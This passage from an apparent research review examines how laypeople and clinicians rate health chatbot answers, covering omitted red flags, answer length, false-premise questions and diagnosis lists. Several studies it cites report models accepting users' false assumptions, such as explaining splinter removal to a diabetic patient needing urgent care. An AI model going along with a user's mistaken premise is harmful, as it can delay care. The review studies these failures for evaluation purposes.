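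The order of the top few qualities is also uncertain. The intervals for usefulness and accuracy overlap, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The difference between usefulness and comprehensiveness is far too large to be due to chance.

Comprehensiveness was the only quality without a statistically significant link to satisfaction. But the regression holds the other scores constant, so if broad answers also seemed more thorough, it may have attributed the effect of breadth to thoroughness. Huang and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that caregivers associated breadth with excessive length.

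"Accuracy" in this study means perceived accuracy, since no clinician graded GPT-4o's answers. The odds ratios don't show that making an answer more useful would make people more satisfied with it. Each caregiver gave all nine scores, so one who liked an answer may have scored it generously on everything. Huang and colleagues varied the style of the answers but did not change one quality while holding the others fixed.

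### What caregivers meant by "lack of detail"

The caregivers also wrote comments on each answer. Of 415 negative comments, 120 complained that the answer was too long or indirect and 116 that it lacked detail. Huang and colleagues found that the caregivers who complained about missing detail often wanted a particular kind of information, not a longer answer. Some wanted to know where the advice came from or the reasoning behind it. Others wanted to know what to do next, which symptoms to watch for, and when to seek help. One wrote that vague guidance could lead a parent to wait when they "should have taken my child to the emergency room already".

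So laypeople do notice some omissions that matter for safety. They can see when an answer gives no time frame or warning signs, because they know such advice exists. They probably find it much harder to notice that one warning sign is missing from a list, or that the advice on when to call a doctor is wrong for the case. The reply to the pregnant woman included advice on when to call a doctor, which may have made it seem more complete.

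Several caregivers said they would rather have a short answer first and ask for more if they needed it. This works well for details that a user knows to ask about. The pregnant woman could ask which moisturiser to use, but she is unlikely to ask about cholestasis unless she has heard of it. A general question such as "could this be serious?" might lead the chatbot to mention it, though a reassuring first reply gives her little reason to ask.

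These caregivers may have been better than most at spotting gaps. About 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, all had looked for medical information online, and childhood infections are familiar to most parents.

### How clinicians define completeness

Researchers define "completeness" in different ways, and DeLucia and colleagues list eight definitions from earlier work. In one, which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2024 under the name "thoroughness", a reply "answers all questions posed by a patient". This is the test users themselves apply. Two others measure how much of a reference answer the reply contains. HealthBench's definition requires all the important information the user needs to be safe and helped.

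DeLucia and colleagues use the definition from MedExpert, the set of graded answers about pregnancy and mental health that Cecil and Freedman re-examined. Under this definition, an omission is missing information whose absence could harm the patient, for instance by delaying care. They turned it into a five-point scale:

| Score | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|
| 1 | A red flag, or another fact without which the advice is immediately dangerous |
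| 2 | Instructions for following the advice safely, such as how often to take a medicine, or its common side effects |
| 3 | What to do if the symptoms persist or get worse |
| 4 | Nothing whose absence would lead to harm |
| 5 | Nothing, and it also anticipates later problems |

The reply to the pregnant woman scores 1 because it omits the red flag. It does give some advice about worsening symptoms, which an answer scoring 3 lacks, but the score depends on the most dangerous omission, so neither that advice nor more remedies would raise it. Caregivers judged comprehensiveness by breadth, so more remedies might well have raised their score for it.

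*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, combines the two tests by giving its top score to any reply, even a short one, that directly answers the question and includes all the essential medical information. The grader, GPT-5.5, compares the reply with an expert-checked reference answer and lowers the score if the reply omits a red flag that the reference contains.

Clinicians have good reason to worry about omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions as appropriate or inappropriate, so a system could err by recommending something harmful or by omitting something necessary. In an updated version with tests from 2026, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

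Depending on the system, about 3% to 25% of cases had a potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. These rates don't apply to laypeople's questions, because doctors wrote the queries and included clinical details that a patient might not know. But they suggest that a reader who checks only whether an answer's statements are true will miss most of the dangerous errors.

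### Agreeing that something is missing

Two raters may both call an answer incomplete but have different omissions in mind. DeLucia and colleagues found this when they tested whether language models could replace clinicians as judges of completeness. They used 540 answers from MedExpert, where clinicians had listed each omission and its severity, and 1,281 from HealthBench, which they compared with criteria written by physicians. Three models judged the answers on scales that varied in detail.

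The models' scores barely distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones. The probability that a model scored a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. DeLucia and colleagues excluded from this range a test in which the models used the same checklist that defined the right verdicts.

DeLucia and colleagues looked at 8,725 comparisons in which the model and the clinician both found an answer incomplete. In just 24.6% of them, the model identified all or nearly all of what the clinician thought was missing. It identified some of it in 45.2% and none of it in 30.2%. The comparison did not penalize models for listing extra omissions, so a stricter one would have found fewer full matches.

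In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the reply didn't warn her to avoid weights that could drop on her abdomen. The model's assessment was that the reply didn't cover when to stop and seek care, or conditions such as pre-eclampsia that would make lifting unsafe. Both omissions seem worth fixing, and a second clinician might have agreed with the model's assessment.

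DeLucia and colleagues treat the clinicians' reasons as the truth, but those lists may be incomplete. Cecil and Freedman found factual errors that MedExpert's clinicians had missed, and the clinicians could have missed omissions too. DeLucia and colleagues also don't report how often two clinicians would give the same reasons, so the 24.6% shows that raters can reach the same verdict for different reasons, but not that models match a clinician's reasons less often than another clinician would. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, sorted the reasons into matches and mismatches, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

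Laypeople and clinicians could give an answer the same completeness score for different reasons. In the bowel disease study by Yan and colleagues, patients and physicians both rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete than the doctors' answers, by almost the same amount. But the patients might have been thinking of practical tips and the physicians of drug interactions. To learn what raters had in mind, researchers would have to ask them to write down what was missing, as MedExpert's clinicians did.

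### When the right reply doesn't answer the question

Some questions rest on a mistake, and answering them as asked could do harm. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 such questions from r/AskDocs. They used GPT-5 to summarise what each patient had asked and what question the doctor's reply answered. They kept a post if the two differed substantially and the doctor had corrected a false assumption. A physician checked 300 of the selected posts and found that only 7 didn't belong.

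The collection came from 33,090 posts, so doctors redirected the question in at least 3% of them. The physician also checked 60 rejected posts and found one that GPT-5 had missed. The true share may therefore be nearer 5%, though a single case is weak evidence.

Doctors redirected patients for several reasons. Some patients didn't realise how urgent their situation was, or wanted help with something dangerous, such as an extreme fast. Others had misread a symptom or assumed a diagnosis, like the person who finds a small bump under an arm and asks for the best lymphoma treatment. Still others wanted a prediction that nobody could make from the information they had given. (The published examples are invented to resemble real posts, for privacy.)

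In another example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin had stubbed her toe. It had turned red, and she asked how best to take out the splinter she thought was in it. Foot infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes, so she needed someone to examine the toe in person straight away. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, swollen or more painful. She had already said it was red, but GPT-5 still went on to explain how to remove the splinter.

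Sambara and colleagues put 100 of the questions to five models. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption and provided what the patient had asked for, as two separate checks. For the second check, physicians had written a criterion for each question, such as whether the reply described removing a splinter. In a sample, GPT-5's judgments matched those of two physicians 93% of the time.

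| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave what the patient asked for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

The two figures for GPT-5 add up to 161%, so it must have done both in at least 61 of the 100 replies. The correction could also be easy to overlook. Physicians read ten of GPT-5's replies that contained a correction, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

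Sambara and colleagues also gave the models a list of the false assumptions that the doctor had corrected. Even with this list, GPT-5 provided what the patient had asked for in 60% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 33%.

This test is strict because a reply that described how to remove the splinter would fail even if it also told the woman to go to hospital, which she might well do. The collection also contains only questions that a doctor had redirected, so a chatbot that redirected every question would get a perfect score, even though people would find it very annoying to use.

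Newer models may do better than these five, but models that reason step by step before replying still have the problem. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested several that were available in December 2025, using questions built around about 13,000 claims, roughly 1,900 of them about health. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, slightly fewer than the same models did without reasoning. When the user demanded a piece of writing with evidence for the claim, the failure rate rose to 37% to 70%. People who are surest of a false belief may therefore be the most likely to get a reply that seems complete to them.

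Asking "does it answer the question?" leads to higher scores for the wrong replies in these cases. The woman with the sore toe would probably say that the splinter instructions answered her question and that "have a doctor look at this today" did not. She would give the lower score to the reply the clinician prefers, even if she read both carefully and rated them honestly.

### How users react when they don't get an answer straight away

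No published study appears to have asked laypeople to rate replies that correct a question instead of answering it as asked. Sambara and colleagues leave users' reactions to future work. They warn that patients may feel dismissed when a doctor redirects them, especially if a chatbot has already accepted their assumption.

The closest evidence is about chatbots that ask questions before they answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, had ten people discuss their own symptoms with two prototypes. One answered immediately, and the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the second. One participant said it felt more like talking to a doctor and found it reassuring that the chatbot wanted to know more before answering.

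People were much less likely to respond when the chatbot's questions came with a long answer. In a second small study, the chatbot answered straight away and put its questions in the middle or at the end of the text. Only one participant in ten replied directly to the questions. Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. If a chatbot asks the pregnant woman about a rash after several paragraphs on moisturiser, she may not answer.

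Sayres and colleagues then built a version that showed its questions in the main column and its best answer so far beside them. They compared it with an ordinary chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a study of 130 people who tried both in random order without knowing which was which. Participants found the new version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use for a future topic. The two versions differed in both layout and questions, so either could explain the result, and no clinician checked whether the extra information led to better advice.

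These results suggest that people will accept a delay if they can see the reason for it, but they may be less accepting of a reply that never gives them what they asked for. In Huang and colleagues' caregiver survey, some participants welcomed advice to consult a professional when the symptoms seemed serious, but found it patronising or dismissive when they thought the problem was minor. Many of the patients whom doctors redirect because their problem is urgent also think it is minor, so they may see a correct warning as a failure to answer.

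## Does a longer answer seem more accurate?

Caregivers who read GPT-4o's answers about childhood infections complained that answers were too long about as often as they complained that answers lacked detail. Length could affect lay ratings because readers may find a longer answer more accurate, more complete, or too long. A reader could have all three reactions to the same answer, since someone bored by its length may still take that length as a sign of expertise.

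Few studies test these effects separately. Most compare a long reply from a chatbot with a short one from a doctor, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in ratings comes from length.

### One long answer and one short one

The physiotherapy survey *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* is the clearest example of this problem. Between January and April 2025, 224 people in Germany read a real question from an online health forum and two replies to it, one written by a physiotherapist and the other by ChatGPT-4, which was given only the question.

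| | Physiotherapist | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 55 words | About 290 words |
| Layout | Two short paragraphs | Three numbered sections with eight bullet points |
| Content | Recommended a back-care programme | Described exercises, with instructions for each |
| Position | Always first | Always second |
| Appropriate length (median, 1 to 5) | 2 | 4 |

Participants rated both replies on empathy, ease of understanding and appropriateness of length, and the ratings differed most on length. On length, 194 people (87%) gave ChatGPT's reply the higher score, four gave it to the physiotherapist's, and 14 rated the two equally. The item didn't distinguish between replies that were too long and too short, but probably few people thought the physiotherapist's 55-word reply was too long.

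Three practising physiotherapists rated the replies for comprehensiveness and clinical accuracy, which the survey did not ask these participants to judge. The median ratings for comprehensiveness were 5 for ChatGPT's reply and 2 for their colleague's. For clinical accuracy, they were 3 ("high") and 2 ("middle"). The clinicians therefore rated the longer reply higher on both measures, and participants may have liked it for its quality.

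Participants may also have liked the bullet points, the exercises or ChatGPT's style. Everyone saw the same two replies, so a preference for any of these would produce the same ratings as a preference for length. With more participants, the researchers could have measured the preference more precisely but not explained it. To isolate length, they would have needed to test other versions, such as ChatGPT's reply cut to 55 words. The researchers acknowledge that length and structure may explain the ratings. They also argue that the fixed order probably worked against ChatGPT, but its detailed reply could just as easily have benefited from following a brief one.

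The participants were not all lay raters, as 37.1% had a degree in a health-related field. A health-related background did not significantly predict whether someone favoured ChatGPT's reply on empathy or clarity, so excluding these people would probably not have changed the result much.

Other comparisons of chatbots with doctors have similar problems. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI-drafted replies to patients were generally longer than clinicians' own. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, trained coders scored replies from ChatGPT and doctors on a three-point scale. ChatGPT's replies were more structured (2.04 against 1.29), contained more biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51) and seemed much less hurried (1.11 against 2.42). Readers who preferred ChatGPT's replies could have been responding to any of these qualities.

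### Do readers find chatbot answers too long?

Some laypeople find long answers too long, but they often prefer them anyway. Vedder and colleagues had patients rate the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.4 and the specialists' 2.4, so patients found the chatbot slightly long-winded and the doctors slightly terse. GPT-4o was closer to the ideal by only 0.2 points. Its answers averaged 607 characters, or roughly 90 words, which is short for a chatbot. The specialists' averaged 263 characters.

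For *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026) recruited 328 patients in hospital radiology departments in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon. Each patient read one question about radiation, with an answer from ChatGPT-3.5 and one from an official website, without knowing which was which. Patients often described ChatGPT's answer as "too long", but on a seven-point scale they rated it 0.65 points higher than the website's for trust and 0.70 points higher for satisfaction.

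Shorter answers sometimes get higher ratings. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, patients rated gastroenterologists' answers about treatment above ChatGPT's (4.54 against 4.21), and their comments suggested that they liked the doctors' brevity and focus. Ratings did not differ significantly on the other two topics or overall.

Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, tested two versions of ChatGPT with patients about to have a hip replacement. One version drew on the hospital's own information document. The other did not, and its answers were about three times as long. Patients were more satisfied with the information from the version that gave shorter answers. False or misleading content appeared in 10% of that version's answers and 38% of the other's, and a physician corrected these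 errors in front of the patient. With only 12 patients in each group, the study can't show whether they valued the brevity, the reliability or the local detail.

### Do longer answers seem more complete?

The study by Vedder and colleagues offers a rough test, because the specialists wrote more when a question was harder.

| Difficulty of question | Specialists: characters | Specialists: completeness | GPT-4o: characters | GPT-4o: completeness |
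|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 162 | 3.3 | 489 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 282 | 3.5 | 674 | 4.6 |
| Hard | 345 | 3.6 | 659 | 4.6 |

As the specialists' answers doubled in length, patients' ratings of their completeness rose by 0.3 points. If that trend continued, an answer of 489 characters would score about 3.8. GPT-4o's answers of that length scored 4.5, so something besides length seems to have raised their ratings. This estimate may understate the effect of length, though, because a hard question needs a longer answer to seem equally complete.

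Some patients are content with a brief answer. In *Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery*, most patients who said ChatGPT had given them extra detail appreciated it. But of the 15 who said it had answered only what they asked, just one wanted more detail.

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, which did not involve AI, shows why readers' sense that a text is complete may be a poor guide to what they have learned. The trial gave 334 people a long, medium or short consent form for medical research and then asked them 14 questions about it.

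| Form | Questions answered correctly | Felt they had all the information they wanted | Found the form too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 65.7% | 85.4% | 39.8% |
| Medium | 79.3% | 79.4% | 12.1% |
| Short | 69.3% | 78.2% | 16.1% |

People who read the medium form understood the most. Readers of the long form could answer fewer questions than the others but felt about as well informed. They were slightly more likely to feel that they had all the information they wanted, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had redesigned the forms as well as shortening them, so length may not be the only cause of the difference in understanding.

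In a May 2026 survey, 62 adults imagined that a close friend had prostate cancer and rated unlabelled answers about the disease from physicians, ChatGPT and Claude. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on clarity, usefulness, appropriate level of detail, trustworthiness, and whether it seemed evidence-based and accurate. The chatbots' answers averaged 4.16 overall and the physicians' averaged 3.62. The gap was smallest for clarity (0.26 points) and larger for level of detail.

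Participants' comments suggest that they wanted explanation, not just more words. They complained that some physicians' answers listed treatments without explaining the differences between them, and they marked down chatbot answers that added undefined medical terms. The largest gap, 0.64 points, was for seeming evidence-based and accurate, and several people said that numbers and named risks had impressed them. No clinician checked the answers for the survey, so the higher scores could reflect better content or only a more convincing appearance.

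### Do longer answers seem more accurate?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly tested whether the length of an answer affects how much people believe it. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). The questions came from academic exams and trivia quizzes, not from patients. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o answered them, and 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was right.

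Each answer came in one of three lengths. The shortest was only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with no explanation and a median of 9 words. The short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones had a median of 64 to 115. Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the text sounded. They showed each participant 40 questions, with one version of the answer to each.

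Participants were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and more confident still in those with a long one. For each comparison, Steyvers and colleagues report a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the results are if length matters than if it doesn't. It was above 100 for the first comparison and 25 for the second, and anything above 10 counts as strong evidence.

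Longer explanations, of up to about a hundred words, did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. With no explanation, participants could rely only on what they already knew, and their discrimination (the probability of rating a random right answer above a random wrong one) was 0.57. With a long explanation, it was 0.54. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the results were about four times as likely if length made no difference to discrimination as if it did.

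All the scores in this experiment were probably somewhat low, because the confident or doubtful wording was unrelated to whether an answer was right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, discrimination was about 0.59 to 0.60, still far below the 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

These results are good evidence that length can raise confidence without improving judgement, but they may not carry over fully to health advice. An exam question has one right answer, while a reply about chest pain may contain a dozen claims, and a frightened reader may read it more carefully. The long explanations also gave more reasons, so participants may have responded to those rather than to the length.

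The effect of length may also level off. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to rate their satisfaction with replies to real patients' messages. Clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, and an increase of one standard deviation in their length was associated with an increase of 0.23 standard deviations in satisfaction. The AI's replies averaged 1,471 characters, and the corresponding increase in satisfaction was 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

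Kim and colleagues suggest that very short replies lower satisfaction, which would explain why extra length helped only the clinicians. But the difference between 0.23 and 0.10 could easily be due to chance. If their explanation were right, length should have mattered most for internal medicine doctors, who wrote the shortest replies (146 characters), yet it had almost no relationship with satisfaction in that group. Satisfaction is also not the same as perceived accuracy.

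In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much the chatbot persuaded them. But tailoring the answers to the user added only 21 words on average, so the experiment was a weak test of length.

A longer answer can also contain worse advice. Jankowski and colleagues included a question about how long a couple should wait after X-rays before trying for a baby. The official answer was that they needn't wait. ChatGPT's reply was more than twice as long and mentioned a wait of one to three months for women after "significant" doses, but didn't explain that ordinary X-rays don't involve such doses. According to the official answer to another question, breastfeeding is considered safe after an injection of contrast dye for a scan, but ChatGPT said that mothers are usually advised to stop briefly. The average ratings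 combine all five questions, so they don't show whether patients trusted ChatGPT more on these two.

Length can't easily explain the small gap that Shekar and colleagues found between lay ratings of high- and low-accuracy AI answers. The high-accuracy answers averaged 43.6 words, the low-accuracy ones 40.0 and doctors' answers 46.9, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Readers trusted the doctors' answers least, even though they were the longest. But nearly all current chatbots write much longer answers than these, so the study can't show how participants would react to a wrong answer several paragraphs long.

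### Length and correctness in one experiment

No published experiment appears to have kept the medical content of a chatbot's answers the same and changed only their length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, came close with reasoning puzzles. They asked 24 working adults whether each of 15 GPT-5 answers, 42 to 150 words long, was right. Eight of the answers were correct, and the researchers had changed the conclusions of the other seven to wrong ones.

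| Length | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −4.0 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 35.3 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 10.2 |

On these figures, people could spot errors in medium-length answers but hardly at all in short ones. However, Friedman and colleagues sorted the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each one at several lengths. The seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, so one or two easy puzzles in the medium group could have produced the whole pattern. The errors were also unusual because the reasoning still pointed to the right conclusion, so a careful reader could notice the contradiction without special knowledge.

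*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* varied the correctness of medical texts and their use of bold type, but not their length. GPT-4o rewrote hospital discharge instructions, either accurately or with important details altered in three places, and some versions had key passages in bold. Participants could check the rewritten instructions against the originals, which were shown alongside. The same design would test whether longer answers seem more accurate if it varied length instead of bold type and left out the originals.

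A test of this would need four answers to each health question: right and short, right and long, wrong and short, and wrong and long. Suppose the right answer tells someone with a cough to see a doctor if it lasts more than three weeks. The wrong answer would say three months. The long versions would make the same claims in more words, and clinicians would check that the extra wording had not changed the advice. Each reader would see only one version of each answer and rate its accuracy, completeness and length, using a two-sided scale for length like the one Vedder and colleagues used.

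The accuracy ratings might look like this, in an invented example:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Long | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.1 |

Here length raises the ratings of right answers by 0.3 points and of wrong ones by 0.5, an average of 0.4. Discrimination, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers, falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Researchers who tested only right answers would miss this drop and might conclude that longer answers do no harm.

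The fall in discrimination is also much harder to detect than the rise in the average rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, researchers would need about 160 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4-point rise in the average, and about 2,500 for the same chance of detecting the 0.2-point fall in discrimination. In practice they would need more, because ratings by the same reader or of the same answer tend to be similar.

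A third length condition, in which the extra text adds true and useful facts, would show whether readers respond to the added information or only to the length. Some of the wrong answers should also leave out a warning sign instead of stating something false. Extra wording might make such an omission even harder to notice.

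## Does it matter whether the answer names the condition the user suspected?

A user who suspects a condition, like the cannabis user who wondered about a heart attack, may find the whole answer more convincing if it names that condition. But the user may have neither that condition nor the one a clinician would suspect.

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has a cough, a slight fever and a sharp pain on one side of her chest when she breathes in. She suspects a pulled muscle because she lifted a heavy suitcase the day before. She doesn't mention that she has just taken a long flight, which makes blood clots more likely. A clinician reading her message would think first of pneumonia. The chatbot lists, in order, a pulled muscle, pneumonia, inflamed rib cartilage, pulmonary embolism and a collapsed lung. A hospital scan later shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung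 that can kill.

| Standard | Condition | Place in the list | Is it first? | Is it in the top five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user suspects | Pulled muscle | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| What a clinician would suspect | Pneumonia | 2 | No | Yes |
| What the user has | Pulmonary embolism | 4 | No | Yes |

The woman would give this answer the top rating because it lists the condition she suspected, and she might then take a painkiller and go to bed. The scan showed that the chatbot had ranked three wrong conditions above the right one. The order may still be reasonable, because a pulled muscle may well be the most likely cause of what she described. But the most likely condition isn't always the most dangerous, so her safety depends more on whether the reply also tells her to get the pain checked that day.

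### How researchers score a list

Researchers usually score a differential diagnosis by *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the right condition is among the first k names. The chatbot's list in the example fails at top-1 and top-3 but passes at top-5.

Top-k accuracy cannot fall as k increases, because the first five names include the first one. If a program picked names at random from 50 possible causes, one of which was right, it would include the right one 2% of the time with one name, 10% with five and 50% with 25. The longest list would reflect no more knowledge than the shortest, and the user would have 25 conditions to worry about. A longer list is also more likely to include the condition the user suspects.

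A symptom checker that lists more diagnoses can be less accurate. *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* reports that Ada made 1,777 suggestions and Symptoma 2,167. Ada's first five suggestions included the patient's exact diagnosis in 27% of cases, compared with 13% for Symptoma. When the researchers also counted plausible diagnoses as matches, the figures rose to 75% for Ada and 64% for Symptoma, so a top-5 score means little unless readers know what counted as a match.

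Naming the right condition doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is right. *The Comparative Sufficiency of ChatGPT, Google Bard, and Bing AI* tested older chatbots on common skin conditions. ChatGPT and Bing included the intended condition in nine out of ten answers to diagnosis questions. Yet reviewers found about half of each chatbot's answers inaccurate or unspecific, although that figure also covers questions about treatment and outlook.

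### SymptomAI

Google researchers tested such lists with real users in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). They offered a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash to American users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions, and 13,917 completed a conversation. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot, and the other four questioned users about their symptoms.

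The reference standard was a diagnosis that users said a healthcare provider had given them. Only 1,228 people reported one, either after the chat or in a follow-up two weeks later. This standard is meant to capture the condition users had rather than the one they suspected, but it depends on their memory and on the provider being right. Users who already had a diagnosis when they opened the chat presumably had that condition in mind, which may have shaped how they described their symptoms.

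Three family doctors examined 517 of these cases. For each case, two doctors read the conversation with the chatbot's suggestions blacked out, and each listed five possible conditions without looking anything up. The third doctor ranked the two human lists and the chatbot's list without knowing who had written which. This doctor then saw the reported diagnosis and marked where, if anywhere, a clinically identical condition appeared in each list.

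The third doctor ranked the chatbot's list best in more than half the cases, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The chatbot's lists were also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. When only one of the two lists contained it, it was the chatbot's about 2.6 times as often as a doctor's.

The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. They did about as well as the chatbot when they were confident in their lists, and worse when they were unsure. Some cases may have been impossible to diagnose from the chat. One user reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition, but began the chat with the single word "fatigue" and then "headache". The reviewing doctor judged that the conversation never produced enough information to support the diagnosis.

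Breda and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check for matches for all 1,228 users. Top-1 accuracy was 43.2% and top-5 accuracy was 72.6%. Top-5 accuracy ranged from about 60% for hormonal, metabolic and kidney conditions to 90% for mental health. These figures may be slightly high, since the checking model counted some matches that the doctors had rejected.

For every 100 users, the first condition listed matched the reported diagnosis for about 43, and one of the next four matched it for another 29 or 30. But the 100 lists contained 500 names, and about 427 of them did not match. Some of those conditions would have been worth ruling out, but a user can't tell which ones.

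All four versions that asked questions were significantly more accurate than the ordinary one. Top-5 accuracy was 77.5% for the two that followed a standard medical history and 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. Later Gemini models produced only slightly better lists from the same conversations, although they might have asked better questions if they had run the interviews themselves.

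### Is an answer more convincing when it agrees with the user?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether laypeople rate a chatbot's answer as more accurate when it names the condition they suspected. The closest experiment measured whether people accept a diagnosis that matches their own.

For that experiment, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (*What's the Difference?*, 2026) had 81 people each read eight short cases. For each case, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded "AI" recommendation, which agreed with them in four cases and contradicted them in the other four, and chose again.

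| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |

When the answer agreed with the participant's diagnosis, confidence rose by almost a full point, whether or not the diagnosis was right. The researchers had scripted an explanation for every option and assigned agreement at random, so agreement gave no information about who was correct. A human-sounding voice had no more influence than a mechanical one.

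Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits one's beliefs. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement. But an unbiased person could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a reader is 60% sure of one diagnosis, gives the other two 20% each, and thinks the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI agrees, the reader should become (0.6 × 0.7)/(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 88% sure. If it names another diagnosis, the reader should switch to that one and be (0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 54% sure, close to the original 60%.

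Participants roughly followed this pattern: those who switched diagnoses were about as confident in the new one as in the old one (0.24 points higher), while the confidence of those who kept their own diagnosis fell by 0.36 points. The results therefore show that agreement is persuasive, but not that people were irrational to be persuaded.

Professionals also seem to trust AI more when it agrees with them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a mock AI recommendation. Participants rated the recommendation as more trustworthy when it matched their own diagnosis.

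Laypeople would presumably also rate a matching answer as more accurate. Landrum and colleagues found that people rate expected advice as more credible than surprising advice, which is consistent with this. But real chatbots often list several conditions, and nobody seems to know how users react when the one they suspected comes fourth out of five. To find out, researchers could ask people what they suspect and then show them lists with that condition first, fourth or missing. Some of the lists would need to be right and others wrong.

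### Where the suspicion comes from

A user may suspect a condition because of something they have just read. This is an example of *availability bias*, the tendency to judge something as more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias using adult ADHD, whose symptoms, such as losing things and drifting off, are familiar to nearly everyone.

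In the first experiment, 104 Americans without an ADHD diagnosis read five social media posts and then rated their own symptoms. Those who read matter-of-fact posts about living with ADHD scored 18.3 out of 36 for inattention, compared with 13.4 for those who read about other conditions. Exaggerated posts about ADHD had no significant effect, apparently because readers found them hard to relate to or believe.

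In the second experiment, 100 people rated their symptoms, read the matter-of-fact posts and rated their symptoms again. For the second rating, a quarter used an ordinary questionnaire and the rest used one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. The plain chatbot asked about symptoms in a friendly, doctor-like way. Another also asked for specific examples of each symptom, and the last one asked about times when the symptom did not occur.

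| Second rating | Inattention before | Inattention after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 13.40 | 15.60 | +2.20 | 0.003 |
| Plain chatbot | 12.12 | 13.08 | +0.96 | 0.012 |
| Chatbot asking for examples | 14.56 | 15.32 | +0.76 | 0.31 |
| Chatbot asking for counterexamples | 15.12 | 15.44 | +0.32 | 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two probing chatbots reduced the bias, because scores did not rise significantly in those groups. The rise with the plain chatbot was significant, but it was only 0.2 points larger than the rise with the chatbot that asked for examples. The paper doesn't report the proper test, which would compare the changes between groups. The published figures imply that none of the chatbots differed significantly from the questionnaire on this measure (p-values of roughly 0.09 to 0.15).

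People who used the probing chatbots reported being less influenced by the posts than people who used the questionnaire, and this difference was significant. However, someone who has just had to justify each symptom may be reluctant to admit that social media swayed them. The experiment measured how people rated their symptoms, not whether they believed they had ADHD, so it can't show whether a chatbot led anyone to drop a suspected diagnosis.

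### When the chatbot gives in

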